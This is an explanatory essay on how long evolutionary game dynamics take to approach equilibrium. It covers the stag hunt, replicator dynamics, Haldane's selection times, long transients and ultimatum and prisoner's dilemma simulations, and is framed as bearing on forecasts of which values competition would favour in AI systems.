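# How long evolutionary game dynamics take to reach equilibrium, and what that means for predicting AI values

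## What does an evolutionary equilibrium predict, and over what stretch of time?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which the success of each behaviour depends on how common it and its rivals are. Game theory began in economics as an analysis of choices by rational players. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith adapted it to animals, which need not reason about their choices. Each individual has a strategy, and strategies that do well spread at the expense of those that do badly. Strategies can spread by inheritance, but also by copying or learning, so economists and social scientists now use the biologists' version to study customs, bargaining and experiments with human subjects.

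Most predictions in evolutionary game theory are that a population will end up at an equilibrium, a state at which selection no longer changes anything. They usually come with no estimate of how long that will take. Often this doesn't matter. A bacterial culture can go through dozens of generations in a day, so a biologist who finds it at equilibrium has little reason to ask how long it took to get there. The time matters when there are few generations, or when payoffs change before the population has adjusted. Both may well be true of AI systems, whose future values some people forecast by asking which values competition would eventually favour.

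### A stag hunt with numbers

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, retell a story of Rousseau's that makes a convenient example. Two people go hunting. It takes both of them to bring down a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the payoffs to each hunter are these:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

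In a very large population whose members meet in random pairs, let x be the share who hunt stag. Stag hunters get an average payoff of 4x and hare hunters always get 3, so stag hunting has the higher payoff only when x is above three quarters. Maynard Smith interpreted these payoffs as fitness, meaning reproductive success. The strategy with the higher payoff then leaves more copies of itself, so its share of the population grows.

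In a game like this, where both players have the same options, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself: if everybody uses it, nobody gains by deviating alone. Stag is one, since a lone deviator would drop from 4 to 3. Hare is another, since a lone stag hunter would get nothing. The third is a mixture of three quarters stag and one quarter hare. Both strategies earn 3 against that mixture, so nobody gains by switching.

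Maynard Smith wanted something stronger than this. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that a rare alternative cannot invade once it is common. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the test in two parts. Write E(p, q) for the payoff to strategy p against strategy q, and let r be the resident strategy. Then r is an ESS if, for every alternative p:

- E(p, r) ≤ E(r, r), so the invader does no better against residents than residents do; and
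- if those two are equal, E(p, p) < E(r, p), so the invader does worse against its own kind than residents do against it.

Stag and hare both meet the condition on the first line by a clear margin. The mixture fails the condition on the second. An invader that always hunts stag ties with the mixture when playing against it, since both earn 3. Against another stag hunter, the invader earns 4 and the mixture earns 3.75. Each extra stag hunter therefore makes hunting stag slightly more rewarding, so more of the population hunts stag and it moves further from the mixture.

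Stag and hare are therefore the attractors of this game, meaning that populations that start near either one stay close to it and eventually approach it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the population approaches that equilibrium. Here hare's basin is every x below three quarters, and stag's is every x above. Hare's basin is much larger, even though everyone is poorer at the hare equilibrium. Predicting which of the two a population will approach requires knowing where it started, as well as what the equilibria are.

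An ESS is stable once a population has adopted it, but that doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe an extreme case. When a strategy is a continuous quantity, such as antler size, there can be an ESS that no small minority could displace if everybody had adopted it, even though populations close to it evolve away from it. They think this makes "evolutionary stability" a misnomer.

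### The replicator equation and its clock

To get from a list of equilibria to a path through time, one needs a rule of motion. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its average payoff in the current population and f̄ the average payoff of everybody, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For the stag hunt, this gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), where x is the share hunting stag. The derivative is zero at the three equilibria, negative between 0 and 3/4, and positive between 3/4 and 1.

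A group of results nicknamed "the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory" connects the equation to the equilibrium concepts. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's version, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the dynamics; every strict Nash equilibrium, where any deviator does strictly worse, is an attractor; and if a population that starts with all strategies present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. These results are the main justification for equilibrium predictions, and a good one, but they only describe what happens as t goes to infinity and don't give a rate of convergence.

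The equation also assumes an infinite population, random encounters, no mutation, and growth that is linear in payoff differences, as Roca and colleagues note. Real populations are finite. Sandholm's *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2014) describes a differential equation as a good approximation to the behaviour of a large population over finite time spans, a qualification that becomes important when the spans are very long.

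What is t, though? In the discrete version of the equation the answer is easy:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) · (fᵢ + c) / (f̄ + c).

One step is one generation, in which the whole population is new. This suits organisms whose generations do not overlap. The constant c is a background payoff, everything that contributes to reproduction apart from the game. (With three or more strategies the discrete version can behave more wildly than the continuous one, and a larger c tames it.)

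The continuous equation suits populations in which births and deaths happen at scattered times, and its unit of time depends on the units of payoff. Doubling every number in the payoff table makes the population move twice as fast through the same states to the same equilibrium. In the discrete version, xᵢ changes by xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/(f̄ + c) over one generation, so one unit of continuous time corresponds to roughly f̄ + c generations.

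Background payoff can greatly change how long a population takes to approach equilibrium. If a stag hunt starts with 76% stag hunters, just inside the basin of stag, their share passes 99% after 7.3 units of time in the continuous-time model. In discrete time, it takes 26 generations with no background payoff, but about 740 with a background payoff of 97, which makes the game a small part of what determines reproduction. These last two populations have the same Nash equilibria, ESSs and basins, so we can't tell them apart by equilibrium analysis.

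In models of learning, agents can change strategies without being replaced, so a "generation" is a round of reconsidering strategies. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, study agents who occasionally compare their latest payoff with a fixed aspiration, drop their strategy if the payoff falls short, and then usually copy another agent's. Their unit of time is the interval in which an agent makes this comparison once on average. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, similarly count roughly how often members of a simulated population have assessed their strategies, and use this count to approximate rounds of a laboratory experiment.

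### Which time to measure

"How long until equilibrium?" can mean at least four things, and they can differ by orders of magnitude in the same game.

A hitting time is the time until the population first reaches some stated set of states. The 7.3 units above are a hitting time. Under the replicator equation a population approaches an equilibrium without reaching it, so a convergence time always needs a tolerance, here one percentage point. It also depends heavily on the starting point, and falls to 2.9 units when 90% of the population starts as stag hunters. In a finite population without mutation, no tolerance is needed, because the process ends when one strategy has taken over completely. Biologists call the time until then the fixation time. Antal and Scheuring show in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that fixation is fast when at least one pure strategy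 is an ESS and slow when the ESS is a coexistence of the two strategies.

Near an attractor, small deviations shrink exponentially, and the relaxation time is how long they take to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the stag hunt, it can be calculated from the payoff table. A rare hare hunter among stag hunters earns 1 less than the average, so the relaxation time there is 1 unit. A rare stag hunter among hare hunters earns 3 less, so it is a third of a unit. Because relaxation time is a local measure, it can be misleading far from equilibrium. At the rate of decay that holds near the stag equilibrium, the share of hare hunters would fall from 24% to 1% in 3.2 units. It actually takes more than twice as long, because the population spends much of that time near the boundary at 75% stag hunters, where the two strategies earn almost the same.

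The other two measures only make sense in models that include chance. Exit time is how long a population stays in one basin before random events carry it into another. Under the replicator equation, a population never leaves its basin, so the exit time is infinite.

Mixing time is about probabilities. When mutation keeps reintroducing lost strategies, a finite population never stops moving, but the probability of finding it in each state settles down to a fixed pattern, the stationary distribution. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, take n as the number of individuals using one of two strategies, Pₜ(n) as the probability of state n at time t, and ψ\*(n) as its stationary value. The distance still to go is

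d(t) = ½ Σ |Pₜ(n) − ψ\*(n)|,

summed over all n, and the mixing time is the first t at which d(t) falls to some small ε. They mostly use ε = 1/4.

Their main result is that these measures are not interchangeable, because whether stronger selection brings a population to equilibrium sooner depends on which one is used. In a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, stronger selection shortens the fixation time and lengthens the mixing time. It drives the population quickly to the nearer end but also holds it there, so probability moves to the other end only very slowly. In a game where two strategies coexist, both effects reverse.

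### Short, medium, long and ultralong

Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time horizons, as do Gale and colleagues. The table combines the two accounts.

| Horizon | What the population does | What one can predict | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Hardly moves | More of the same | The starting state |
| Medium run | Responds to selection or begins to learn | A direction, and with good rates a path | The starting state and the fine detail of how strategies spread |
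| Long run | Settles at an equilibrium | Which equilibrium | The basin in which it started |
| Ultralong run | Jumps between basins after random shocks | The share of time at each equilibrium, sometimes nearly all at one | How the noise works; history no longer matters |

The term "long-run equilibrium" has two meanings. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) adds continuing mutations to a game with finitely many players and shows that this drastically reduces the set of equilibria. It calls the remaining ones "long-run equilibria", but Binmore and Samuelson would call them ultralong-run equilibria. The starting point can affect the outcome in Binmore and Samuelson's long run, but not in their ultralong run. For example, a stag hunt that starts with 76% of players hunting stag ends, in their long run, with everybody hunting stag.

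Binmore and Samuelson defend the replicator equation as an approximation to their learning model in the long run. They reject it for the ultralong run because letting the population grow to infinity first removes the rare shocks that matter later.

In the medium run, a population can appear to have reached equilibrium when it hasn't. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Traditional theory predicts the smallest possible offer, since a responder who cares only about money should take anything above zero. Gale and colleagues simulated the game with 40 units to divide and two populations, starting with every strategy equally common and letting a small fraction of each population misread the game and pick at random. In one run, that fraction was 1 in 100 for proposers and 1 in 10,000 for responders. After about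 12 rounds' worth of strategy revision, the share of proposers making each offer had stopped changing to five decimal places, and at least 98% of them offered 9 units. When the simulation ran on until nothing changed to fifteen decimal places, the usual offer was 1 unit.

Gale and colleagues agree that much experimental data comes from the medium run, but they expect medium-run predictions to depend on fine details of the learning process, whereas long-run predictions often depend only on qualitative features of a model. They would therefore rather design experiments that last long enough to reach the long run. That is sensible in a laboratory, where the experimenter can add rounds and keep the payoffs fixed, but a forecaster usually can't choose the number of generations.

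The number of generations also doesn't determine by itself whether a population is near equilibrium. After 26 generations, the stag hunt with no background payoff has passed 99%, which is close to equilibrium by any reasonable tolerance, while the one with a background payoff of 97 has moved only from 76% to 76.2%.

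## How many generations does steady selection take?

The time is easiest to calculate when there are two types and one always outgrows the other by the same factor. Suppose a population has 1 individual of type A for every 99 of type B, and A multiplies 10% faster. After one generation there are 1.1 of A for every 99 of B, and after two there are 1.21. The ratio of A to B grows by 10% every generation, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each time.

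If A's share of the population is x, that logarithm is ln(x/(1 − x)), which statisticians call the log-odds. It is −4.6 when A has 1% of the population, 0 at 50% and +4.6 at 99%. Its rise per generation is the selection advantage s, the difference in log growth between the two types. Going from a share of x₀ to a share of x₁ therefore takes

T = [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))] / s

generations. The replicator equation leads to the same rule. Strategy i grows at rate fᵢ − f̄ and strategy j at rate fⱼ − f̄, so the population average drops out when one subtracts the second from the first:

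d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = fᵢ − fⱼ.

The table gives the number of generations for several starting shares and advantages.

| Change in share | Rise in log-odds | s = 0.01 (1.01 times as fast) | s = 0.1 (1.1 times) | s = 0.69 (2 times) | s = 0.92 (2.5 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 240 | 24 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 460 | 46 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2 | 919 | 92 | 13 | 10 |
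| 0.1% to 50% | 6.9 | 691 | 69 | 10 | 7.5 |
| One in a million to 50% | 13.8 | 1,382 | 138 | 20 | 15 |

A type has to grow about 2.5 times as fast as its rival to go from 1% to half the population in five generations, and 6.3 times as fast to reach 99% in the same time.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out this case in a 1924 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). Haldane measured selection by a coefficient k, where 1 − k of the weaker type survive to breed for every one of the fitter type. When k is small, it is almost the same as s. With k = 0.001, Haldane found that the fitter type needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99%. Its share rises fastest at 50% and more slowly towards either end. At s = 0.01, for example, a type takes 70 generations to go from 1% to 2%, and also 70 to go from 50% to 67%. Selection is equally strong in both periods, but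 someone who watched only the first would probably conclude that little was changing.

These times are for types that breed true, and Haldane found that selection was slower under every other system of inheritance he examined. Even if nobody who shows a recessive trait ever breeds, the trait takes about 1,000 generations to fall from a quarter of the population to one in a million, because nearly all the remaining copies of the gene are in individuals who don't show it.

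### What sets the time

The starting share has a fairly small effect on how long a type takes to spread. Making a type ten times rarer at the start adds only 2.3/s generations, which is 23 when s is 0.1. But a type that starts as a single copy can easily disappear by chance. In 1927 Haldane showed that a single new mutation with a small advantage k has only about a 2k probability of becoming established. With a 1% advantage, that is one chance in fifty, so a population may wait longer for a mutant that survives than for that mutant to spread.

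The size of the advantage matters much more, since the time is inversely proportional to it. The relevant advantage is the one across the whole population, which can be much smaller than the advantage in a direct contest. Haldane gave the example of three litters of 20 embryos, one all strong, one all weak, and one half and half. Each litter has room for only 10 to survive, and strong embryos survive 50% more often than weak ones where the two compete. If all 60 competed freely, 18 strong and 12 weak would survive. But if they compete only within litters, 16 strong and 14 weak survive, because the embryos within each of the first two litters are equally strong. The log-odds of being strong rise by 0.13 instead of 0.41, so selection acts at about a third of the speed.

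The remaining factor is how much the game contributes to total fitness, which depends on the background payoff. If one strategy always earns 4, its rival always earns 3, and there is no background payoff, s is ln(4/3), or 0.29, and the better strategy goes from 1% to 50% in 16 generations. If both also receive a background payoff of 97, s is ln(101/100), or about 0.01, and the same change takes 462 generations.

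Game theorists call the second situation weak selection. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, define it as selection in which even large differences in payoff make only small differences to fitness. Many results in the field assume weak selection because it simplifies the mathematics. This does little harm in an infinite population, where the strength of selection affects only the speed of evolution. In a finite population, it can also change the outcome. In one of their examples, players can contribute to a common pot, take from it without contributing, or contribute and also pay to punish those who don't. With rare mutations, punishers are the most common type in the long run under weak selection, but free riders are the most common under moderate selection. When Wu and colleagues drew two-player games with three strategies at random,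 the ranking of strategies changed at least once in about a quarter of them as selection grew stronger. Such changes were more frequent in games with more strategies. So we can't always assume that stronger selection would just reach the outcome predicted by a weak-selection model sooner.

### When the advantage depends on the population

In most games s isn't constant, because payoffs change as the population does. If the advantage never falls below some positive minimum, the rise in log-odds divided by that minimum is still an upper limit on the time. Hirota (2026) derives such a limit in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, for games between two populations with any finite number of strategies. The target is a strict Nash equilibrium in which each population uses a single strategy. Hirota calculates how far ahead of every alternative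 the target strategies must be for their payoff advantage to be positive and stay positive. From any such starting point, the time to come within a tolerance ε of the equilibrium is at most the remaining rise in the log ratio divided by the smallest payoff gap at the start.

How far this limit exceeds the actual time depends on where the populations start. In the stag hunt, if two populations both start with 90% stag hunters, the limit for passing 99% is 4.0 units of time, and they actually take 2.9. If both start at 76%, the limit is 86 units and the actual time is 7.3. The limit is much too high in the second case because the gap starts at only 0.04, and the limit doesn't account for the gap widening as stag hunters spread.

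The simple limit also covers fewer starting points as games get larger. Hirota tested random games, choosing one strict equilibrium in each as the target. With two strategies per player, 63% of starting points met the condition for the limit. With four, only 1.7% did, although 68% of starting points led to the target. Hirota's broader test certifies convergence from some states where the target strategy initially becomes less common, but the simple time limit doesn't apply to them.

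Dividing by the smallest advantage is no use when a population settles at a mixture, because the advantage there is zero. The standard example is Hawk–Dove, a model of animal conflicts by Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that costs C. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs are:

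| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If x is the share of hawks, hawks earn 1 − 2x more than doves. They do better when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population approaches an even split. The replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

To find the speed near equilibrium one can linearise it, which means keeping only the terms proportional to the deviation. Let x = ½ + ε, with ε small. Then x(1 − x) is about ¼ and 1 − 2x is −2ε, which gives

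dε/dt ≈ −ε/2.

A deviation from equilibrium therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time and halves every 1.4 units. In general, the rate is x\*(1 − x\*) multiplied by how steeply the advantage falls as x rises, where x\* is the equilibrium share. Roca and colleagues use different Hawk–Dove payoffs, which put the equilibrium at two thirds hawks, and the same calculation gives a rate of 0.67.

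Converting this into generations again depends on how much the game affects fitness. In *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation*, weak selection means a background reward R much larger than V and C. With R = 100, each unit of payoff changes fitness by about 1%, and a deviation from the even split takes about 140 generations to halve. A population that starts with 1% hawks needs roughly 1,100 generations to come within one percentage point of the even split. Hawks spread quickly at first, but their advantage shrinks as the population approaches that split.

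In coordination games such as the stag hunt, the advantage can grow instead. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) describes a case where this makes convergence extremely fast. Members of two populations meet in pairs. If they use the same strategy, both receive the same positive payoff, whose size may depend on the strategy. Otherwise, both get nothing. Generations are discrete, and there is no background payoff.

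Each strategy's growth factor is then proportional to its own share in the other population, and after one generation the two populations have identical shares. From that point, the ratio between the payoffs of any two strategies squares every generation, so a ratio that starts at c is c^(2ᵗ) after t generations. A ratio of 1.1 passes 20 in five generations and 190,000 in seven. If it grew by a steady 10% per generation instead, it would take 127 generations to pass 190,000. The number of generations needed to come within ε of equilibrium grows only like log log(1/ε), so extra precision adds very few generations.

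The fast result depends on mismatched pairs having zero fitness. It doesn't apply to Mehta and colleagues' main interest, genetics under weak selection, where they assume that every combination of genes has a fitness close to 1. Suppose that each of two strategies earns 1 for a match, and that the ratio of their shares starts at 1.1 in both populations. Adding a background payoff of 99 for everyone lengthens the change from seven generations to about 1,700.

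Selection can be even faster if only one type reproduces. Haldane noted that a breeder who removes every animal with a dominant trait eliminates the trait in one generation.

### Replacing many genes

All these times are for a single contest. In "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957), Haldane suggested that when selection is replacing many genes in a species, it can complete about one replacement every 300 generations.

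Haldane counted the deaths needed for a better gene to replace a worse one. In each generation, a fraction kq of the population dies because it lacks the better gene, where k is the strength of selection and q is the share that lacks it. Over the whole replacement, these deaths add up to about −ln p₀ times the population size, where p₀ is the better gene's initial share. This total doesn't depend on k, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes longer. If the gene starts at 1 in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population. It is usually higher in organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical value.

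He then assumed that a species could withstand losing about 10% of its members to selection in each generation. At that rate, deaths totalling 30 times the population would take 300 generations. Under much more intense selection, like that on the peppered moth after industrialisation, he got 43 generations.

The 300 generations are the average interval between replacements, and a single replacement can take longer. In an organism with one copy of each gene, a gene with a 1% advantage takes about 1,400 generations to spread from 1 in 10,000 to 99% of the population, so several replacements would be under way at once.

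Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision". *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces the dispute that followed. Warren Ewens objected that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every favourable gene, who probably doesn't exist. Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to be present in a population of a million, which cut the interval between gene replacements to about 20 generations for genes with a 1% advantage. Maynard Smith argued that genes can reinforce one another's effects, so that one death contributes to several replacements. His model also assumed that the surviving half of a population could always restore its numbers, and Matheson and colleagues think it is unclear how much of the extra speed came from that assumption. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow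 report that the mathematician William Feller also objected, arguing that replacing a gene may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated because he neglected changes in population size.

Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently derived a version of the limit that doesn't rely on an ideal individual. A population can lose only the offspring it produces beyond those that replace the adults without shrinking. If each adult leaves b offspring for selection to act on, gene replacements must be at least −ln p₀ / ln b generations apart, where p₀ is the gene's starting frequency. For a gene that starts at 1 in 10,000, this is 97 generations when b is 1.1, the equivalent of Haldane's 10%, but only 13 when b is 2.

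This seems the soundest form of the argument, but it depends on b, and Haldane's 10% rested on very little data. Matheson and colleagues estimated the proportion of deaths that contributed to selection in an experiment with 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small flowering plant, under eight sets of growing conditions. It ranged from 8.5% to 95%. These were experimental plots, and a species with few offspring may be able to lose a much smaller share of them to selection. Matheson and colleagues also found that no general formula gives the limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life, because the limit depends on when crowding restricts the population.

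## Why can a population stall long before it reaches equilibrium?

Steady selection is slow only when the selection advantage is small. But some populations change quickly, then hardly at all for a long time, and then quickly again, even though nothing in their environment has changed. Ecologists call the slow period a long transient. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) outlined a classification of the causes, and *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) worked it out in detail.

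One definition of a long transient requires that all parameters stay constant while the system either looks stable for a long time and then abruptly changes its behaviour, or drifts very slowly towards its final state. In ecology, "long" means much longer than a generation. The mathematical criterion is that setting some parameter closer to a critical value can make the transient arbitrarily long. For simple systems without randomness, Morozov and colleagues describe saddles, ghost attractors, and variables that change at very different speeds as the three main causes. Evolutionary games can also stall because selection against a strategy weakens as its opponents disappear.

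### Saddles

A saddle is a rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. The name suggests a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down from a peak can slow down before rolling off into a valley.

In a game, a state where everybody uses the same strategy is often a saddle. Suppose B beats A, and C beats B. A population of mostly A, with a few of the others, first moves towards all B. It then stays there until C, which is still rare, has had time to grow. If C has a share δ when B takes over, and then grows at rate λ, the log-odds rule for steady selection gives a wait of about

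(1/λ) ln(1/δ).

With λ = 0.05 and δ = one in a million, that is 276 units of time.

Selection can make δ very small as the population approaches a saddle. If A stays common for 100 time units and C does worse than A by 0.1 during that time, C's share relative to A's falls by a factor of about 22,000. This decline adds 200 time units to the later wait at B.

Morozov and colleagues give a laboratory example, the flour beetle *Tribolium*. Its numbers typically end up oscillating, but in many experiments they first stayed roughly constant for a long time. A quite accurate model of the beetles' dynamics has a saddle, and these populations probably stalled because they started close to it. Some populations with similar starting numbers didn't stall.

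### Ghost attractors

A population can also linger where there is no equilibrium at all, if there would be one under slightly different conditions. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = μ + x².

When μ is negative, there are two equilibria, a stable one at −√|μ| and an unstable one at +√|μ|. As μ rises they approach each other, merge at μ = 0, and disappear. For positive μ, x always increases, but near zero it increases only at a rate of about μ. The time to pass through from far below zero to far above is

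π/√μ,

which is 31 units when μ is 0.01 and 314 when μ is 0.0001. The system spends half of that time within √μ of zero, where the equilibrium used to be. This remnant is a ghost attractor.

Morozov and colleagues illustrate such a stall with a model of plankton and the oxygen they produce. Below a critical rate of oxygen production, the only attractor is extinction. When production is just below that rate, oxygen falls quickly at first, then stays within 10% of its ghost value from about time 30 to time 300 before collapsing. They also link ghost attractors to some real shifts, including those from coral to algae on Caribbean reefs and from large plants to murky water in lakes. These transients lasted between five and fifty generations.

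Evidence for a ghost attractor in a particular ecosystem is usually indirect. *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, by Francis, Abbott and colleagues, gives the example of lakes that remain murky after people have reduced the phosphorus flowing into them. A review of eight lakes in Europe and the United States found that all eventually responded, after 5 to 30 years. A ghost attractor could explain such delays, but so could phosphorus leaking back out of the sediment.

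### Selection that fades

Selection against a strategy can depend on opponents who are themselves becoming rare. Suppose A and B earn the same against A, but B earns 1 less than A against B. If x is the share of B, B's average disadvantage is x, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −x²(1 − x).

When x is small, the solution is close to 1/(t + 1/x₀), where x₀ is the starting share. B's share therefore eventually falls like 1/t, much more slowly than the exponential decline under steady selection. It takes 92 units of time to fall from 10% to 1%, and another 902 to reach 0.1%. With a constant disadvantage of 0.1, which is B's disadvantage at the start, the first drop would take 24 units and the second 23. Haldane's recessive trait persists for the same reason.

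Selection can also fade before it eliminates a strategy. If a strategy's disadvantage starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.5, because the opponents who cause it are dying out, the disadvantage adds up to only 2 over all time, so the log-odds of the strategy's share fall by only 2. A strategy that began with half the population ends with 12%, even though it never did better than its rival.

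### Fast and slow variables

When one part of a system changes much faster than another, the fast part settles at a level set by the current state of the slow part, and then seems to stop. If the slow part moves at speed ε, it takes 1/ε units of time to move a distance of 1, or 100 units of time when ε = 0.01. Such differences in speed are common in nature. For example, phytoplankton can grow 10 to 30 times faster than the zooplankton that eat them.

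Morozov and colleagues simulate two competing species, one of which grows 500 times faster than the other. The fast species eventually wins, but first its numbers fall almost to zero, because the slow species starts out common and takes a long time to decline. Anyone who watched only the first twenty time units would probably conclude that the fast species was going extinct.

### Offers in the Ultimatum Game

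In the Ultimatum Game run described earlier, proposers settled on offers of 9 out of 40 for a while before drifting down to 1, the traditional prediction. Gale and colleagues made 25 such runs, giving each responder a lowest acceptable offer and varying only the noise, which is the fraction of each population that misread the game. The table shows the most common offer once nothing was changing any more, measured to fifteen decimal places.

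| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1%** | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.1%** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **0.01%** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| **None** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Much earlier, when offers were stable to only five decimal places, the most common offer was 9 in 21 of the 25 runs and 7 in the other four. The runs took between 12 and 74 units of time to reach that point. Of the 21 runs that seemed to have settled at 9, only 11 stayed there.

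To find out why, Gale and colleagues analysed a smaller game with two possible offers. A high offer gives both players 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. Without noise,

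dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Accepting is never worse than refusing, but it is better only when somebody makes a low offer, so dy/dt is zero when x is 1. A low offer is the better choice only if more than two thirds of responders would accept it. Every state with only high offers and y of at most two thirds is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and these states form a line. A population that approaches this line stops because selection on responders falls to zero. If something then moves it slightly along the line, nothing moves it back. The only equilibrium that attracts everything near it is the traditional one, where all offers are low and all responders accept.

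Noise changes this because misguided proposers keep making a few low offers, which favours responders who accept them. Misguided responders choose at random, which pulls the share who would accept a low offer back towards one half. Gale and colleagues show that when noise is small, the outcome depends on the ratio between the two noise levels. If responders are more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as noisy as proposers, there is a second true attractor, where nearly all offers are high and between 50% and 59% of responders would accept a low one. At lower ratios that attractor doesn't exist, and the population eventually leaves the line for the traditional equilibrium.

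It may take a very long time to leave. Suppose 0.1% of proposers are misguided, nearly all offers are high, and responders are evenly split. About one offer in a thousand is then low, so accepting earns only 0.001 more than refusing. From the equations with noise, one can calculate roughly how long y takes to pass two thirds, after which low offers pay:

| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Time to pass two thirds |
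|---|---|
| Equal | 380 units |
| 5 times | 1,150 units |
| 5.8 times | 7,300 units |
| Above 5.83 times | Never |

A ghost attractor causes the increase in time as the ratio approaches 5.83. All the finite times are also inversely proportional to the noise, so with a tenth of the noise in both populations they would be ten times as long. The population would still end up in the same place, because the ratio determines that and would not change.

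Which offers are true attractors in the full game therefore depends on who makes more mistakes. Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more, because a responder facing a low offer loses little by misreading the game. When they made noise depend on the stakes in this way, responders ended up two to four times as noisy as proposers, and the final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they ran. But they warn against taking the number 9 seriously, because the final offer is lower if, for example, misguided responders mostly accept very low offers. In the small game, the second attractor disappears at any noise ratio if an accepted low offer gives the proposer 5 instead of 3, as long as misguided responders are evenly split.

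### Cooperation with a known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the same pair plays a known number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, since nothing comes after it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

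Selection can follow the same steps. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) studies strategies that cooperate for k rounds, as long as the partner does too, and then defect. If everybody cooperates for k rounds, a player who stops one round earlier gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 in that round and loses nothing afterwards. So each of these cooperative populations is a saddle.

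With the payoffs above, the replicator equation gives the length of each stop. Take a four-round game that starts with nearly everybody willing to cooperate for all four rounds and 0.1% using each of the other strategies. Players who stop after three rounds have an advantage of 1, so they overtake the rest after ln(1,000), or 6.9, units of time. During those 6.9 units, stopping after two rounds earns 2 less than stopping after three, because it gives up a round of mutual cooperation. The log ratio between these two strategies therefore falls by 13.8. It then rises by only 1 per unit, so the recovery takes 13.8 units and the next takeover comes at time 20.7. The same thing happens at each later step, and the time of each takeover is three times that of the one before:

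| Most common strategy from then on | Time of takeover |
|---|---|
| Stop after 3 rounds | 7 |
| Stop after 2 rounds | 21 |
| Stop after 1 round | 62 |
| Never cooperate | 186 |

In a ten-round game, the last takeover would come after about 136,000 units.

These long waits depend on the population being infinite. In the four-round game, the share that never cooperates falls to about one in 10⁵⁴ before it starts to rise. No real population is large enough to contain so small a share, so the strategy would die out, and cooperation would last until a mutation brought the strategy back. If mutation instead keeps every strategy at one in a million or more, no stall lasts much longer than 14 units of time, and cooperation unravels within about 140 even in the ten-round game.

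Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found stalls of this kind in simulations. Populations would "pseudo converge" to partly cooperative states that lasted for extended periods before defectors exploited and eliminated cooperation. Nachbar also re-examined the best-known earlier simulation, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, where cooperation did well. Axelrod had left out so many strategies that cooperation was a true equilibrium of the restricted game and pure defection was not. For the unrestricted two-round game, Nachbar proved that cooperation dies out if the population starts with a mixture of strategies. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, extended the result to any known number of rounds. These theorems are for dynamics without mutation. Lindgren and Verendel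 found that with mutation and some additional strategies, the population can cycle instead.

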